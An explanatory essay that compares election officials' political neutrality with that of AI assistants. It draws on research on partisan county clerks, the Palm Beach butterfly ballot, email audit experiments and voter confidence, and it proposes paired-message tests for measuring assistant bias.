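# What AI assistants can learn about political neutrality from the people who run elections

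## What does it mean for an election authority or an AI assistant to be neutral?

Political neutrality means serving people on rival political sides without favouring any of them. Judges, civil servants and public broadcasters all owe the public some version of it. Election administrators owe an unusually strict one, because they run the contest that decides who governs while holding opinions, voting and, in some countries, belonging to a party. They work for an election authority, the office or commission that runs elections in a country, state or county. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the public has also taken political questions to AI assistants, which are general-purpose conversational products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

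Some of those questions used to go to the election office. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) lists how to register, when the primary is, where to vote and who is on the ballot for governor. That overlap might justify a comparison on its own, but a stronger reason is that election offices and AI assistants both serve people who disagree with each other, and both need the trust of the side that loses. An election settles a dispute only if the losers accept that they lost. For an assistant, the losing side is the user who learns that a favourite claim is false, or whose party looks worse after an honest comparison. If such users conclude that the assistant favours the other side, they will stop asking, and correct answers will no longer reach them. Election administrators have worked on this problem for generations, and AI developers for about four years. The analogy is imperfect, since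 an assistant doesn't certify results and its developer is usually a private company, but it gives AI developers a standard to compare their work against.

### What election authorities do, and who runs them

An election authority registers voters, designs ballots, runs polling places, counts votes and certifies the result, formally declaring the totals final. Legislatures set the broad rules but leave many decisions to election officials. In a review of research on American election officials, UCLA political scientist Thompson (2024) lists choices that often fall to local offices: how many polling places to open and where, whom to hire as poll workers, which machines to buy, when early voting runs, and whether to count a provisional ballot (one cast before staff have confirmed the voter's eligibility).

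This room for choice is usually called discretion, and most of it has political effects. A polling place in the suburbs gives suburban residents a shorter trip and city residents a longer one, and in much of the United States those two groups vote differently. An official cannot avoid the problem by declining to choose, because the polling place has to go somewhere.

Scholars usually sort election authorities, also called electoral management bodies (EMBs), into three models. *Academic Research on EMB Independence*, by James, Garnett and Campion, traces this scheme to a 2000 study by Rafael López-Pintor. Under the independent model, a commission outside the executive branch runs elections and controls its own budget, as in Canada and India. Under the governmental model, a ministry or local government runs them, as in Denmark and Switzerland. Under the mixed model, a ministry or local government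 organises the vote and a separate body sets policy or supervises, as in France, Japan and Spain. The paper notes that early studies using this classification found mixed effects on the quality of elections. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the classification doesn't show who appoints an authority's head or who can dismiss them.

The United States belongs to the governmental group, but it usually chooses local election officials through partisan politics, which few other democracies do. Nearly 2,900 American counties administer their own elections, and in 84% of them, by the count Thompson cites, voters choose the election official in a partisan race or a partisan official appoints one. Nonpartisan officials appointed with the involvement of both parties are rare. The person who decides where the polling places go may have run for the job under a party label, and often also records the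 county's deeds and marriage licences. An official who ran under a party label has a side, so their neutrality has to depend on how they do the work.

### Where an assistant's political conduct comes from

An AI assistant has no party registration, but its training and instructions shape its answers on politics. The developer first trains a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. The model learns facts from this text, along with habits of emphasis, such as which arguments usually accompany a topic and which words writers use for a policy. The developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, often working from written guidelines that cover political subjects. Finally, the assistant receives a set of standing instructions, called a system prompt, before a conversation begins. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon,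 while retraining takes much longer.

The finished product may also adapt to its user. Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project explains in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) that ChatGPT's memory feature uses earlier conversations to shape later answers, even when the user never asked it to remember anything. With memory off, the model often still has access to the user's full name and approximate location. Researchers who test a bare model through a programming interface miss this personalization, along with the effects of the system prompt and search tools.

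NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, as he goes through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The assistant had previously refused to discuss politics with him. This time it said that it should not tell him how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. When he raised immigration in the Senate race, it listed several positions of the Republican, Shelley Moore Capito. There was less public material on her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and ChatGPT did not fill the gap with generic Democratic positions. That decision was defensible, since filling the gap would have meant guessing, but it left one candidate with a thinner entry than the other. An election official would recognise this as discretion, although here no identifiable person exercised it on the day. The researcher Rafael Batista told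 NPR that developers do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models select sources, so outsiders struggle to know what biases might be at work.

### How many people ask

Estimates of the share of American adults who use AI for election information range from 8% to 40%. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the low figure, from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults conducted from 12 to 18 October 2026. The high figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The Algorithms+Elections Project compares the two and attributes the gap to how the question is asked.

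Other surveys are easier to interpret once you know what they asked. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, roughly 56% said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, which leaves about 44% who do. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), published in the newsletter caucusai, reports a May survey by the polling firm Change Research of 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked about chatbots in general and about the AI summaries that now appear above many search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) has the most recent figure on those summaries.

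| What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They are using a chatbot for information on the 2026 elections | 8% of adults | Van Green |
| They get news from chatbots | 13% of adults | Gottfried and colleagues |
| They plan to seek political information from chatbots | 15% of registered voters | caucusai |
| They have used AI for election-related information | 40% of adults | National Conference on Citizenship and Carter Center |
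| They use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | about 44% of adults | Verasight |
| They read AI summaries in search results | 60% of adults | Gottfried and colleagues |
| They come across such summaries at least sometimes | 77% of adults | Eddy |

Pew's October question covered only the present, one set of elections and one kind of tool. The phrase "have used AI" is broader and could include someone who asked a single question months ago, and "politics" covers far more than elections. Pew also finished interviewing 16 days before the vote, too early to count people who read up at the last minute. The 8% figure, which amounts to more than 20 million American adults, is therefore a good estimate of deliberate chatbot use for the midterms as of mid-October. But it is a poor estimate of how many voters saw AI-written election information, since anyone who types a candidate's name into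 a search engine may get an AI summary without asking for one.

According to a news report on the same survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of these users wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard. Forty per cent, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Logs of real conversations show a heavier focus on facts. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe an analysis by Jonathan Nagler of New York University. Political questions made up between 5% and 18% of queries to Grok and ChatGPT, and requests for facts far outnumbered requests for a judgement. The two findings are compatible because Pew counted people and Nagler counted queries, and the same person can ask ten questions about dates and positions but only one about how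 to vote.

### Four senses of neutrality

OpenAI referred NPR to a page stating that the company monitors bias in its models to keep ChatGPT's responses "politically neutral". The phrase could mean at least four things, and arguments about bias often go wrong because the two sides have different meanings in mind.

*Neutral aim* is acting without intending to help or hurt any side. *Neutral treatment* is applying the same rules and the same effort to every side. *Neutral effect* is leaving no side better or worse off. *Perceived neutrality* is how far people of different parties believe someone is neutral, whether or not that is true.

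The ideas of neutral aim, treatment and effect come from political philosophy, where philosophers have debated whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), separated neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect and gave up on the latter as impracticable, because any constitution will help some ways of life to spread and others to fade. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), argued for another option, neutrality of treatment, in which a state's policies accommodate rival ways of life equally, whatever happens to them afterwards. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), took neutrality to mean helping or hindering the parties equally, and doubted that it was a sound ideal for governments.

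Raz also made a distinction that suits election offices well, between comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything relevant to the conflict between the parties, and narrow neutrality, which covers only things the parties would not want if there were no conflict. When a county widens a suburban road, it makes it easier for suburban voters to reach the polls, but people want roads whether or not there is an election, so the road falls under comprehensive neutrality but not narrow neutrality. An election authority owes the parties equal treatment in the things that exist only because of the contest, such as ballots, polling places and recounts.

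Neutrality of aim is hard to observe, and for an assistant it is unclear whose aim matters. Philosophers dispute whether a language model has intentions, so it is safer to examine the intentions of the people who train it. Even if those intentions are blameless, the assistant may still favor one side because of habits of emphasis that it picked up from its training text without anyone intending it.

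Different rules can each fairly be called equal treatment. An election authority could provide one polling place for every 3,000 voters, which suits cities, or one for every hundred square miles, which suits the countryside. An assistant's developer faces a similar choice between giving each party's claims equal space and holding them to the same standard of evidence. When the evidence favours one side, these two rules produce different answers.

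Judging neutrality by its effects requires a baseline to compare them with. Alan Montefiore, in *Neutrality and Impartiality* (1975), imagined a father whose two children each ask for his support in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older, stronger child wins. To even their chances, he has to help the younger, which the older is unlikely to consider neutral. In an election, an accurate count may leave the loser worse off than an inaccurate one would have, but people don't regard that as a failure of neutrality. The sensible baseline is the votes that people meant to cast. For an assistant's answer to a factual question, it is presumably what a well-informed person would believe.

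Lopsided effects are still worth looking for because they can reveal unintended faults. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton that tested AI answers to questions about when, where and how to vote. Accuracy was mostly between 92% and 95%, but it was consistently lower for questions in Spanish than for those in English or Chinese. Presumably no developer intended this, but if people who ask in Spanish lean towards one party in a given state, that party's voters will get wrong answers more often.

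### The butterfly ballot

The best-known example of a choice that was neutral in one of these senses but not in another is the ballot used in Palm Beach County, Florida, in the 2000 presidential election. Theresa LePore, the county's supervisor of elections, had won the post as a Democrat. Fitting all ten presidential tickets on one page would have required small type, and the county had many older voters. LePore enlarged the type and spread the names over two facing pages, with one column of punch holes down the middle. George W. Bush, the Republican, was first on the left-hand page and Al Gore, the Democrat, was second. Pat Buchanan of the small Reform Party was first on the right-hand page. The holes alternated between the pages, so Bush had the first hole, Buchanan the second and Gore the third. A Gore supporter who saw his name second on the left-hand page and punched the second hole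 voted for Buchanan. Bush's supporters ran much less risk of such a mistake because his name and his hole both came first.

Buchanan received about 3,400 votes in Palm Beach County. *The Butterfly Did It* (Wand, Shotts and colleagues, 2001) estimates how many were mistakes. It models the expected vote for Buchanan in each of 3,053 American counties, and Palm Beach had the most anomalous excess. The paper also compares election-day votes with absentee votes, because absentee ballots did not use the butterfly layout. Buchanan's share of the county's election-day vote was four times his share of its absentee vote, and no other Florida county had a significant gap. His election-day votes also tended to come from Democratic precincts and from people who had voted for the Democratic Senate candidate, which was not true of other Reform candidates in the county. The paper concludes that the layout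 led more than 2,000 Democratic voters to choose Buchanan by mistake. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by a certified margin of 537 votes. The estimate leaves out the more than 19,000 Palm Beach ballots that officials rejected because voters had punched more than one hole for president.

In no serious account of the episode was LePore trying to hurt Gore, so her aim was neutral or, if anything, friendly to him. Whether she treated the candidates neutrally depends on how the treatment is described, since every voter at the polls got the same ballot but the candidates did not get equally clear positions on it. The effect was about as far from neutral as that of an administrative decision can be. A simple theory of bias would have predicted that the ballot would help LePore's own party, but it hurt that party's candidate.

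It can also be a mistake to infer a partisan aim from a partisan effect. Thompson retells a study of North Carolina in 1992, when Republicans held the majority on every county election board. Some voting equipment made it easy to vote for one party's whole slate, which helps whichever party is locally dominant. Boards in mostly Republican counties were more likely to have this equipment than boards in mostly Democratic ones, as one would expect if Republican boards were helping their own side. But a large majority of boards told the researchers that their equipment dated from before 1984, when Democrats had controlled every board, so the Republicans had inherited the pattern. An AI assistant's answers may likewise favour one party without anyone having intended it, though the slant would still need fixing.

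Perceived neutrality can change independently of the other three. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. The presidency changed parties in between. Some of the agencies' conduct may also have changed, but members of the two parties were judging the same agencies, and their trust moved in opposite directions. In the same survey, 34% of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in government certifications of the coming midterm results, 33% had moderate trust, and 32% had little or none.

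### Settled and contested questions

An election authority or an AI assistant can be neutral between parties without being neutral about everything they dispute. A question is settled if evidence or a lawful procedure has answered it, even if some people reject the answer. It is contested if informed people disagree about it because the evidence is inconclusive or their values differ.

Florida in 2000 has an example of each. Who won the state is a settled question, because Florida certified Bush's victory, the US Supreme Court stopped the recount, and that procedure was final. Whether Gore would have won on a clearer ballot is a question for evidence, and the work of Wand and colleagues makes a "yes" very likely. Whether Florida should have held a fresh vote in Palm Beach County is a question of values, because answering it means weighing the wish to get the voters' intentions right against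 the need for elections to end. The state's Supreme Court declined to order a new vote, which determined what happened but didn't show that it was the fairest outcome. An assistant that confuses these questions may present Bush's victory as a matter of opinion, or dismiss good evidence about the ballot because the result was official.

Contested questions can be about facts or values, and one policy usually raises both kinds. For example, laws that require voters to show photo identification raise the factual question of how many eligible people they keep from voting. They also raise the value question of how many would be too many, given any fraud the laws prevent or confidence they create. Two people who agree on every number can still disagree about the second question.

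More evidence can narrow the factual part of a dispute over voter identification laws. Hajnal, Lajevardi and Nielson reported in 2017 that strict identification laws sharply reduced turnout among minority voters. Grimmer and colleagues reanalysed the data a year later and found that the result did not hold up. In 2021 Cantoni and Pons, using a nationwide panel of voters from 2008 to 2018, found no significant negative effect on registration or turnout, overall or for any racial group. If a 2017 guideline required an assistant to treat the size of the effect as entirely unresolved, it would need revising now, but this evidence would not require changes to a guideline on whether such laws are just.

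## Do officials with party ties tilt the elections they run?

On average, American county officials with party ties do not noticeably help their party's presidential candidates. The best evidence comes from *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?* (Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson, 2023), which collected the results of 5,880 elections for county clerk or its equivalent, from 1,313 counties in 21 states between 1998 and 2018. In those states, one official who runs under a party label has sole or primary responsibility for elections. But field experiments have found that election offices treat some voters worse than others, in ways too small or too scattered to show up in vote totals.

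### Why near-ties are informative

Comparing votes in counties with Democratic and Republican clerks is a misleading way to judge whether clerks tilt elections. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Partisan election administrators don't tip the scales* (2023), Thompson said that Democratic presidential candidates receive about 10 percentage points more of the vote in counties with Democratic clerks than in counties with Republican ones. That gap would exist even if every clerk were scrupulous, because people who like Democrats tend to vote for them for both clerk and president.

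Researchers can estimate the official's effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares only counties where the race for clerk was nearly tied. If the Democrat won with 50.1%, rain or a badly timed leaflet could have given the job to the Republican. Control of the election office changes abruptly when a candidate passes 50%, but the county's politics, population and geography do not. Counties where the Democrat barely won should therefore resemble counties where the Democrat barely lost in everything that came before the clerk's election. If Democratic presidential candidates later do better in the counties where the Democrat barely won, the official is the likely cause.

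Exact ties almost never happen, so the authors estimated what would happen at a tie from the races around it:

Y = μ + τD + f(M) + ε

Y is the Democratic share of the county's vote in a later presidential election. D is 1 if a Democrat won the clerk's race and 0 if a Republican did. M is the Democrat's share of the two-party vote in that race minus one half, so a tie is zero. f(M) lets the presidential vote vary smoothly with the clerk's margin, μ is a baseline, and ε is everything else. τ is the jump in the presidential vote at the tie, which is the effect of having a Democrat in the office instead of a Republican. The main estimate uses 408 races in which the Democrat's share was within nine points of 50%, with more weight on the closest.

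Even similar counties vary a lot in how they vote, so the researchers first predicted each county's presidential result from its previous one, using a separate formula for each state and year. They then looked for a jump in the part the prediction missed. This reduced the standard error, a measure of the estimate's imprecision, from 2.4 points to 0.7. It also corrected for an imbalance in the widest set of races they tried, where counties that narrowly chose a Democratic clerk had already voted 4 points more Democratic in the previous presidential election. That gap is more than chance would readily explain, but it was smaller and compatible with chance in narrower sets.

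This office also carries a particular danger, because clerks may run elections in which they are candidates. If clerks could win their own close races by cheating, the winners and losers would no longer be comparable. The party already holding the office won slightly more close races than it lost, but the difference was small enough to be luck.

### The estimates

The table compares counties that have a Democratic election official with similar counties that have a Republican one. Each 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error reported by Ferrer and colleagues.

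| Outcome | Average level | Difference under a Democrat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic share of presidential vote | – | 0.0 points | −1.4 to +1.4 |
| Turnout of voting-age residents | – | +0.1 points | −0.7 to +0.9 |
| Polling places per 1,000 residents | 0.98 | −0.07 | −0.24 to +0.10 |
| Votes cast provisionally | 0.5% | 0.0 points | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| Provisional ballots rejected | 48% | −5.9 points | −17.7 to +5.9 |
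| Absentee ballots rejected | 2.8% | +1.0 points | −2.1 to +4.1 |
| Voting-age residents registered | 86% | +1.9 points | +0.1 to +3.7 |
| Registered voters removed from the list | 9% | +0.4 points | −1.0 to +1.8 |
| Registered voters who are Democrats | 49% | +0.1 points | −1.1 to +1.3 |
| Voters who waited over 30 minutes | 4.5% | −2.0 points | −6.3 to +2.3 |

According to the paper's summary, clerks give their party an advantage of less than 0.4 points. That describes the central estimates, and the interval for the main one extends to 1.4 points. But the estimates compare Democratic clerks with Republican clerks, so they add together any favouritism on both sides. If clerks of both parties helped their own side equally, 1.4 points would mean 0.7 from each.

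The result holds up well in subsets of the data. There was no significant advantage in any presidential election from 2004 to 2020, or in the 14 states where one official does nearly everything. A further test included races won with up to 75% of the vote, because clerks who won comfortably might feel freer to cheat. With these races included, Democratic presidential candidates did 0.4 points worse under Democratic clerks, a difference that could be chance. Clerks also did not raise turnout where their party had a majority and lower it where it did not, as they would if they were trying to win votes for the party.

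The evidence on policies is weaker. The interval for rejected provisional ballots runs from 18 points fewer to 6 points more, a range compatible with quite different conduct. Registration is the only policy in the table with a difference that chance would not easily explain, and the paper notes that among so many outcomes one may look significant by luck. A result in the appendix is more awkward. In Democratic-majority counties, Democratic clerks' rejection rate for provisional ballots was 25 points lower than Republican clerks', with an interval from 9 to 42 points. One would expect this if Democratic clerks were generous to their own party's voters, or if Republican clerks were strict with the other party's. The estimate comes from only 98 observations and is one of 24 such estimates, so it may be a fluke, but it deserves a follow-up. It would also have had little effect on results, because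 provisional ballots were about 0.6% of votes in those counties, and a 25-point change in rejections would affect roughly one vote in 700.

A second study examined the location of polling places. According to Thompson, the researchers compared North Carolina in 2012, when Democrats controlled every county election board, with 2016, when Republicans did. Boards moved the polling places of about 16% of their own party's voters and 15% of the other party's. They also did not move polling places closer to their own party's voters or farther from the other party's.

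### Why clerks might not help their party

One explanation is that clerks avoid offending moderate voters because they want to be re-elected. A test of this used Indiana, where clerks can serve only two consecutive terms and so can't seek re-election during the second. Clerks did not help their party more in that term. But the test covered 66 counties and had a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the result is suggestive at best.

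Another possibility is that clerks see no point in risking favouritism because one county rarely decides a statewide race. If so, favouritism should appear where it would be easiest or most useful, such as in racially segregated counties, where an official can more easily guess how a neighbourhood votes, or in large counties in closely fought states. The study found no significant advantage in any of these counties.

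That leaves two explanations they consider more plausible. People who run elections may agree about how to do it more than the public does, and their tools may not change results much. When a polling place moves, many voters find another way to vote, and any extra voters that a convenient location attracts may resemble those who were already voting. As Thompson told the Niskanen Center, if clerks' similar views are the reason, replacing them with people who hold very different ones could change how elections are run. A more partisan generation of clerks would be less of a threat if the reason is weak tools.

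### What the close-election design cannot rule out

The study can reliably detect only effects of about 1.5 percentage points or more, but much smaller advantages can decide elections. Florida's certified margin in 2000 was less than a hundredth of a point. The butterfly ballot reduced Gore's share of the vote in Palm Beach County by roughly half a point, and the study would probably have missed a shift of that size even if every clerk in the country had produced one.

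An average can also hide a few serious offenders. If one clerk in fifty moved the county's result by 10 points and the rest did nothing, the average effect would be 0.2 points, well within the interval. The data cover only county officials in past elections, so they don't show whether the state officials who interpret election law for all counties tilt results. Counties missing from the data tended to be smaller and more southern, and to have larger Black and Hispanic populations.

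The results don't carry over to other countries either. Ferrer and colleagues cite research by Erik Herron on Ukraine, where control of an election commission raised a party's vote share by a few percentage points. Party ties can tilt elections, but they don't seem to in the typical American county.

### Earlier studies of partisan officials

Research before 2023 was less reassuring. The review that accompanies the close-election study covers 22 findings. Seven show a difference between Democratic and Republican officials, four show no difference, and eleven show a difference only under some condition, most often that one party dominated the area. For instance, Kimball, Kropf and Battles (2006) found that the numbers of provisional ballots cast and counted in the 2004 election varied with the combination of the official's party and the local voters' party.

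Burden, Canon and colleagues surveyed 1,200 local officials in Wisconsin, where some municipalities elect their clerk and others appoint one (*Selection Method, Partisanship, and the Administration of Elections*, 2013). Turnout was lower where an appointed official's party differed from that of the local electorate, but only if the official was a Republican. Elected officials supported voter access more than appointed ones did, and were less concerned about ballot security and administrative costs.

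These studies mostly compare places that had different officials, which may also differ in other ways. A Democratic town with a Republican clerk may be unusual for reasons that also lower its turnout. The close-election study is therefore better evidence about cause and effect. It is also precise enough to conflict with at least one earlier result. In an unpublished 2009 paper, Bassi, Morton and Trounstine reported an effect on the Democratic share of turnout about twice as large as the smallest effect the newer design could detect. But the close-election study cannot overturn findings about a single procedure, such as whether to accept a doubtful provisional ballot, because those decisions can be unfair without measurably changing the totals.

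### How officials answer voters' questions

Field experiments assign the treatment at random, which avoids the problem of comparing different places. For *What Do I Need to Vote?* (2014), White, Nathan and Faller posed as ordinary voters and emailed more than 7,000 local election officials in 48 states in September 2012. Half the emails mentioned news about voter identification laws and asked what the sender needed in order to vote. The other half asked whether someone had to vote in the primary to vote in the general election. The sender's name was José Martinez, Luis Rodriguez, Greg Walsh or Jake Mueller. Within each state, the researchers paired similar jurisdictions and chose at random which of the two would get an email from a sender with a Latino name.

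The researchers analysed emails to 6,825 officials in 46 states, after dropping two states where officials had forwarded or discussed the emails. About 71% of the emails received a reply. Emails from Latino names were 5 percentage points less likely to get a reply to the question about identification (interval 2 to 8), and 2 points less likely to get one to the simpler question about primaries (interval 0 to 5). Research assistants who could not see the names graded the answers about identification. Replies to Latino names were 4 points less likely to be fully accurate and more often avoided the question, for example by asking the sender to telephone.

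White and colleagues found little sign that the officials' own party explained the gap. In a later article, they attributed it to implicit bias, which people can have while sincerely believing in equal treatment. This is an interpretation, because the experiment measured replies and not motives. But the gap is good evidence of unequal treatment, whatever its cause.

Two other experiments varied the sender's politics. Porter and Rogowski (2018) wrote to officials in Wisconsin and found a partisan difference in reply rates only in jurisdictions that leaned heavily to one party. For *Was There Partisan Bias In The Local Administration of the 2020 Elections?*, Heseltine emailed over 4,000 officials in all 50 states a month before the election, with a message that hinted at support for the Democrats, the Republicans or neither. Officials replied to 76% of the messages, and the hint did not affect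 the reply rate, but it sometimes affected what they wrote. In places that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, officials were 7% more likely to mention early in-person voting to an apparent Republican than to someone who gave no hint, and 4% more likely to mention voting by mail. There was no such difference in places that had voted for Hillary Clinton. Heseltine classified officials by how their area voted, not by their own party, so the result does not prove that Republican officials were favouring Republicans. It does show that counting replies is not enough, because two voters can both get a polite, accurate answer when only one is told about all the ways to vote.

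These findings are compatible with fair results overall. Few voters email their election office, and most who get no reply can find the answer elsewhere. A five-point gap in replies in every county might not visibly change a presidential result, but it would still mean that officials had failed to treat voters neutrally.

### Having a leaning and acting on it

Officials have political leanings about elections. In *Ballots and Beliefs*, Manion, Kimball and colleagues (2026) asked local officials and the public the same questions shortly before the 2020 and 2024 elections. They surveyed 857 officials in 2020 and 658 in 2024, along with national samples of 1,000 people. In 2024, officials rated their confidence in their own state's vote count at 4.7 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the public. Officials rated their confidence in the national count at 4.0, compared with 3.4 for the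 public.

Republicans had less confidence than Democrats in both groups, but the gap was smaller among officials. It was wider in 2024 than in 2020, for officials as well as the public. Experience seems to bring officials of both parties closer to agreement on how well elections work, but to have little effect on their views of some policies. For example, Republican and Democratic officials were as far apart on requiring photo identification as Republicans and Democrats in general. The true gaps may be larger than those in the survey, because about 30% of officials declined to give a party and Manion and colleagues counted them as independents.

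So officials who disagree along party lines about how elections should work still run elections with similar results. This supports a distinction between having a leaning and acting on it, and it makes an official's party registration poor evidence of bias. But the rules may partly explain the similar results. A clerk who favours photo identification can't impose it, because the state makes that decision, so the fact that the clerk doesn't impose it is little evidence of self-restraint. Many clerks do have a say over early voting, and on that issue officials' views differ less by party than the public's do.

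If White and colleagues are right about implicit bias, some officials treated voters unequally without wanting to. Asking them about their beliefs would not have revealed the bias.

### What would count as evidence for an AI assistant

An assistant's answers to a political questionnaire are more like an election official's survey responses than the official's work. They may reveal a leaning, but evidence of how the assistant behaves has to come from the help it gives people.

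The email experiments are easy to adapt to AI assistants. A tester can send an assistant pairs of messages that are identical except for the user's name or a line implying a party, then have graders who cannot see that detail score the answers. Given what Heseltine found, the scores should cover accuracy and completeness as well as whether the assistant answered. Researchers studying officials had to match one county with another, but a tester can send both versions to the same assistant, and do so many more times. If about 70% of messages get a useful answer, a test needs roughly 1,400 messages of each version for a good chance of detecting a five-point gap, and roughly 130,000 of each for a half-point gap. The United States has only about 8,000 local election officials, so nobody could run the larger test on them.

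The tests also need to include tasks that leave the assistant some discretion, such as summarising a candidate's record or choosing which arguments to put first. When a question has one correct answer, such as a registration deadline, a political leaning has little room to affect the reply. If an assistant passes only on such questions, its apparent neutrality may just reflect a lack of discretion, like that of the clerk who has no say over photo identification.

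A closer equivalent of the near-tied elections would be to train two versions of a model that differ in political leaning and as little else as possible. A developer could then assign users to them at random and compare how well each version helped and what its users came to believe. If the versions answered a questionnaire differently but helped everyone equally well, that would be strong evidence that the leaning did not affect the work. Outsiders generally cannot run this experiment because they don't control the training.

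Any such study should report the smallest difference it could have detected, and the assistant's results on its worst topics as well as its average. An assistant could be badly slanted on one topic and fair on a hundred others, and its average would still look fine. The standard for small biases should also be stricter for assistants than for clerks. Clerks lean in both directions, so their small biases may partly cancel out across a state, while an assistant used in every county could repeat the same bias everywhere.

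## Why do voters distrust elections that are run fairly?

Voters see very little of an election. They know how long they queued and whether the poll workers seemed competent, but they can't watch the count in another state, or most of the count in their own county. So they judge the election mainly by its result, and tend to be more confident that officials counted properly if their side won. They are also influenced by what party leaders say about the election, and they trust their own polling place more than places they have never been. Officials can therefore run an election well and still lose the confidence of many voters once the result is known.

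### The winner effect

States United Democracy Center, a group that supports state election officials, and the polling firm YouGov surveyed the same 1,222 Americans just before and just after the November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won many offices across the country. The center's report, *After the Midterms, More Americans Are Confident in Our Elections* (2026), shows that the share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. The share of Republicans who were only slightly or not at all confident rose from 34% to 39%. Independents hardly changed. Political scientists call this pattern, in which confidence rises among supporters of the winning side and usually falls among supporters of the losing side, the winner effect.

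The same people answered both times, so the change can't be due to a different mix of respondents. The two parties' figures can't be compared directly, though, because one measures high confidence and the other measures low confidence. The five-point rise among perhaps 400 Republicans is also close to what chance could produce, while the Democrats' 17-point rise is far too large to be due to chance.

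A larger Pew survey, *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026), covers 7,692 people who said they had voted. The figures below come from a news report on it, *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026).

| What voters believed after the 2026 midterms | Backed a Democrat for the House | Backed a Republican for the House |
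|---|---|---|
| Officials ran the elections well nationwide | 97% | 63% |
| The nationwide count of polling-place ballots was accurate | 97% | 76% |
| The nationwide count of mail ballots was accurate | 94% | 44% |
| The count of their own ballot was accurate | 98% | 81% |

Pew asked these questions only after the election, so the gaps mix the effect of winning with whatever differences existed before.

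For the longer American record, Sances and Stewart (2014), in *Partisanship and Voter Confidence, 2000–2012*, collected about 30 national surveys. People tend to be more confident after an election than before it, whoever wins, so looking only at the winners would exaggerate the effect. The paper therefore subtracts the losers' change from the winners' change:

winner effect = (W₂ − W₁) − (L₂ − L₁)

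Surveys before and after the election measured the share of each candidate's voters who were very confident in the count. For the count of their own vote, that share rose by about 20 percentage points among the winner's voters and fell by about 2 among the loser's, a difference of 22 points (95% interval 6 to 38). For the count of the whole country's vote, the difference was 32 points (14 to 50).

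The paper's neatest test resembles the near-tie comparison of county clerks. Barack Obama won the presidency in 2012, but his share of the vote passed 50% in only some states. At that threshold, the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in their own state's count jumped by 28 points, while their confidence in the national count did not jump. The quality of the counting can hardly have changed at exactly 50%, and in opposite directions for the two parties, so voters were apparently judging their state's officials by who had carried the state.

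The effect does not appear after every election. Charles Stewart found hardly any sign of it after the 2018 midterms (*Voter Confidence in the 2018 Election*, Election Updates), and Clinton (2025) notes in *Contingent Confidence* that there was no immediate shift after the 2022 midterms either. In both years one party won the House and the other held the Senate, so perhaps voters react less when each side can claim a victory.

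The trust voters gain when their candidate wins doesn't seem to last. Kousser, Prather and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust in American Elections Has Declined Since 2024* that Republicans' trust in the national count rose from 54% before Donald Trump's 2024 victory to 82% just after it, then fell to 65% a year later. Democrats' trust fell from 89% to 77% and then to 64% over the same period. Some of the later fall may be because the last survey asked about a future count, which people trust less.

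The winner effect isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who knows almost nobody on the other side may sincerely expect a landslide, so a defeat gives them some evidence that something went wrong. Clinton favours a less charitable explanation, motivated reasoning, in which people doubt the count because that is easier than accepting that others rejected their views. In 2024, the voters most hostile to the other party changed their minds the most, which fits motivated reasoning. But those voters probably also overestimate their party's popularity the most, so the finding doesn't rule out the first explanation.

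### What party leaders say

Confidence can also change before anyone has won or lost. AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) compares polls of registered voters taken before the 2022 and 2026 midterms. The share of Democrats with a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the count fell from 75% to 55%, while the Republican share rose from 26% to 38%. Independents stayed at 34%. On a slightly different question, Pew Research Center (2026) found a similar fall among Democrats, from 81% in 2022 to 58% in July 2026.

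The presidency had changed hands in between, and President Trump had tried to expand federal authority over elections through executive orders and lawsuits. About nine in ten Democratic voters told the AP-NORC pollsters that presidential attempts to influence elections were a major problem, compared with about two in ten Republicans. About seven in ten Republicans said the same of ineligible people voting, compared with a quarter of Democrats. The Democrats' worry was partly about things the president had openly done, so this is not simply a case of people distrusting a fair process. But that worry also lowered their confidence in counts that state and local officials would run.

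Leaders' words and election results usually arrive together, so their effects on voters' confidence are hard to separate. Clinton came closest to separating them, using about 2,000 interviews a day around the 2024 election. Republicans' confidence in the national count more than doubled, rising 31 points, as soon as the networks projected Trump's victory, even though Republican leaders had spent months warning of fraud. That speed suggests the result mattered more than the warnings. Democrats' confidence fell by only 12 points, probably partly because Kamala Harris conceded promptly, whereas Trump had refused to accept his defeat in 2020. Twice as many Democrats were confident in the count after losing in 2024 as Republicans were after losing in 2020. Clinton cautions that the surveys measure the combined effect of the outcome and the messages about it.

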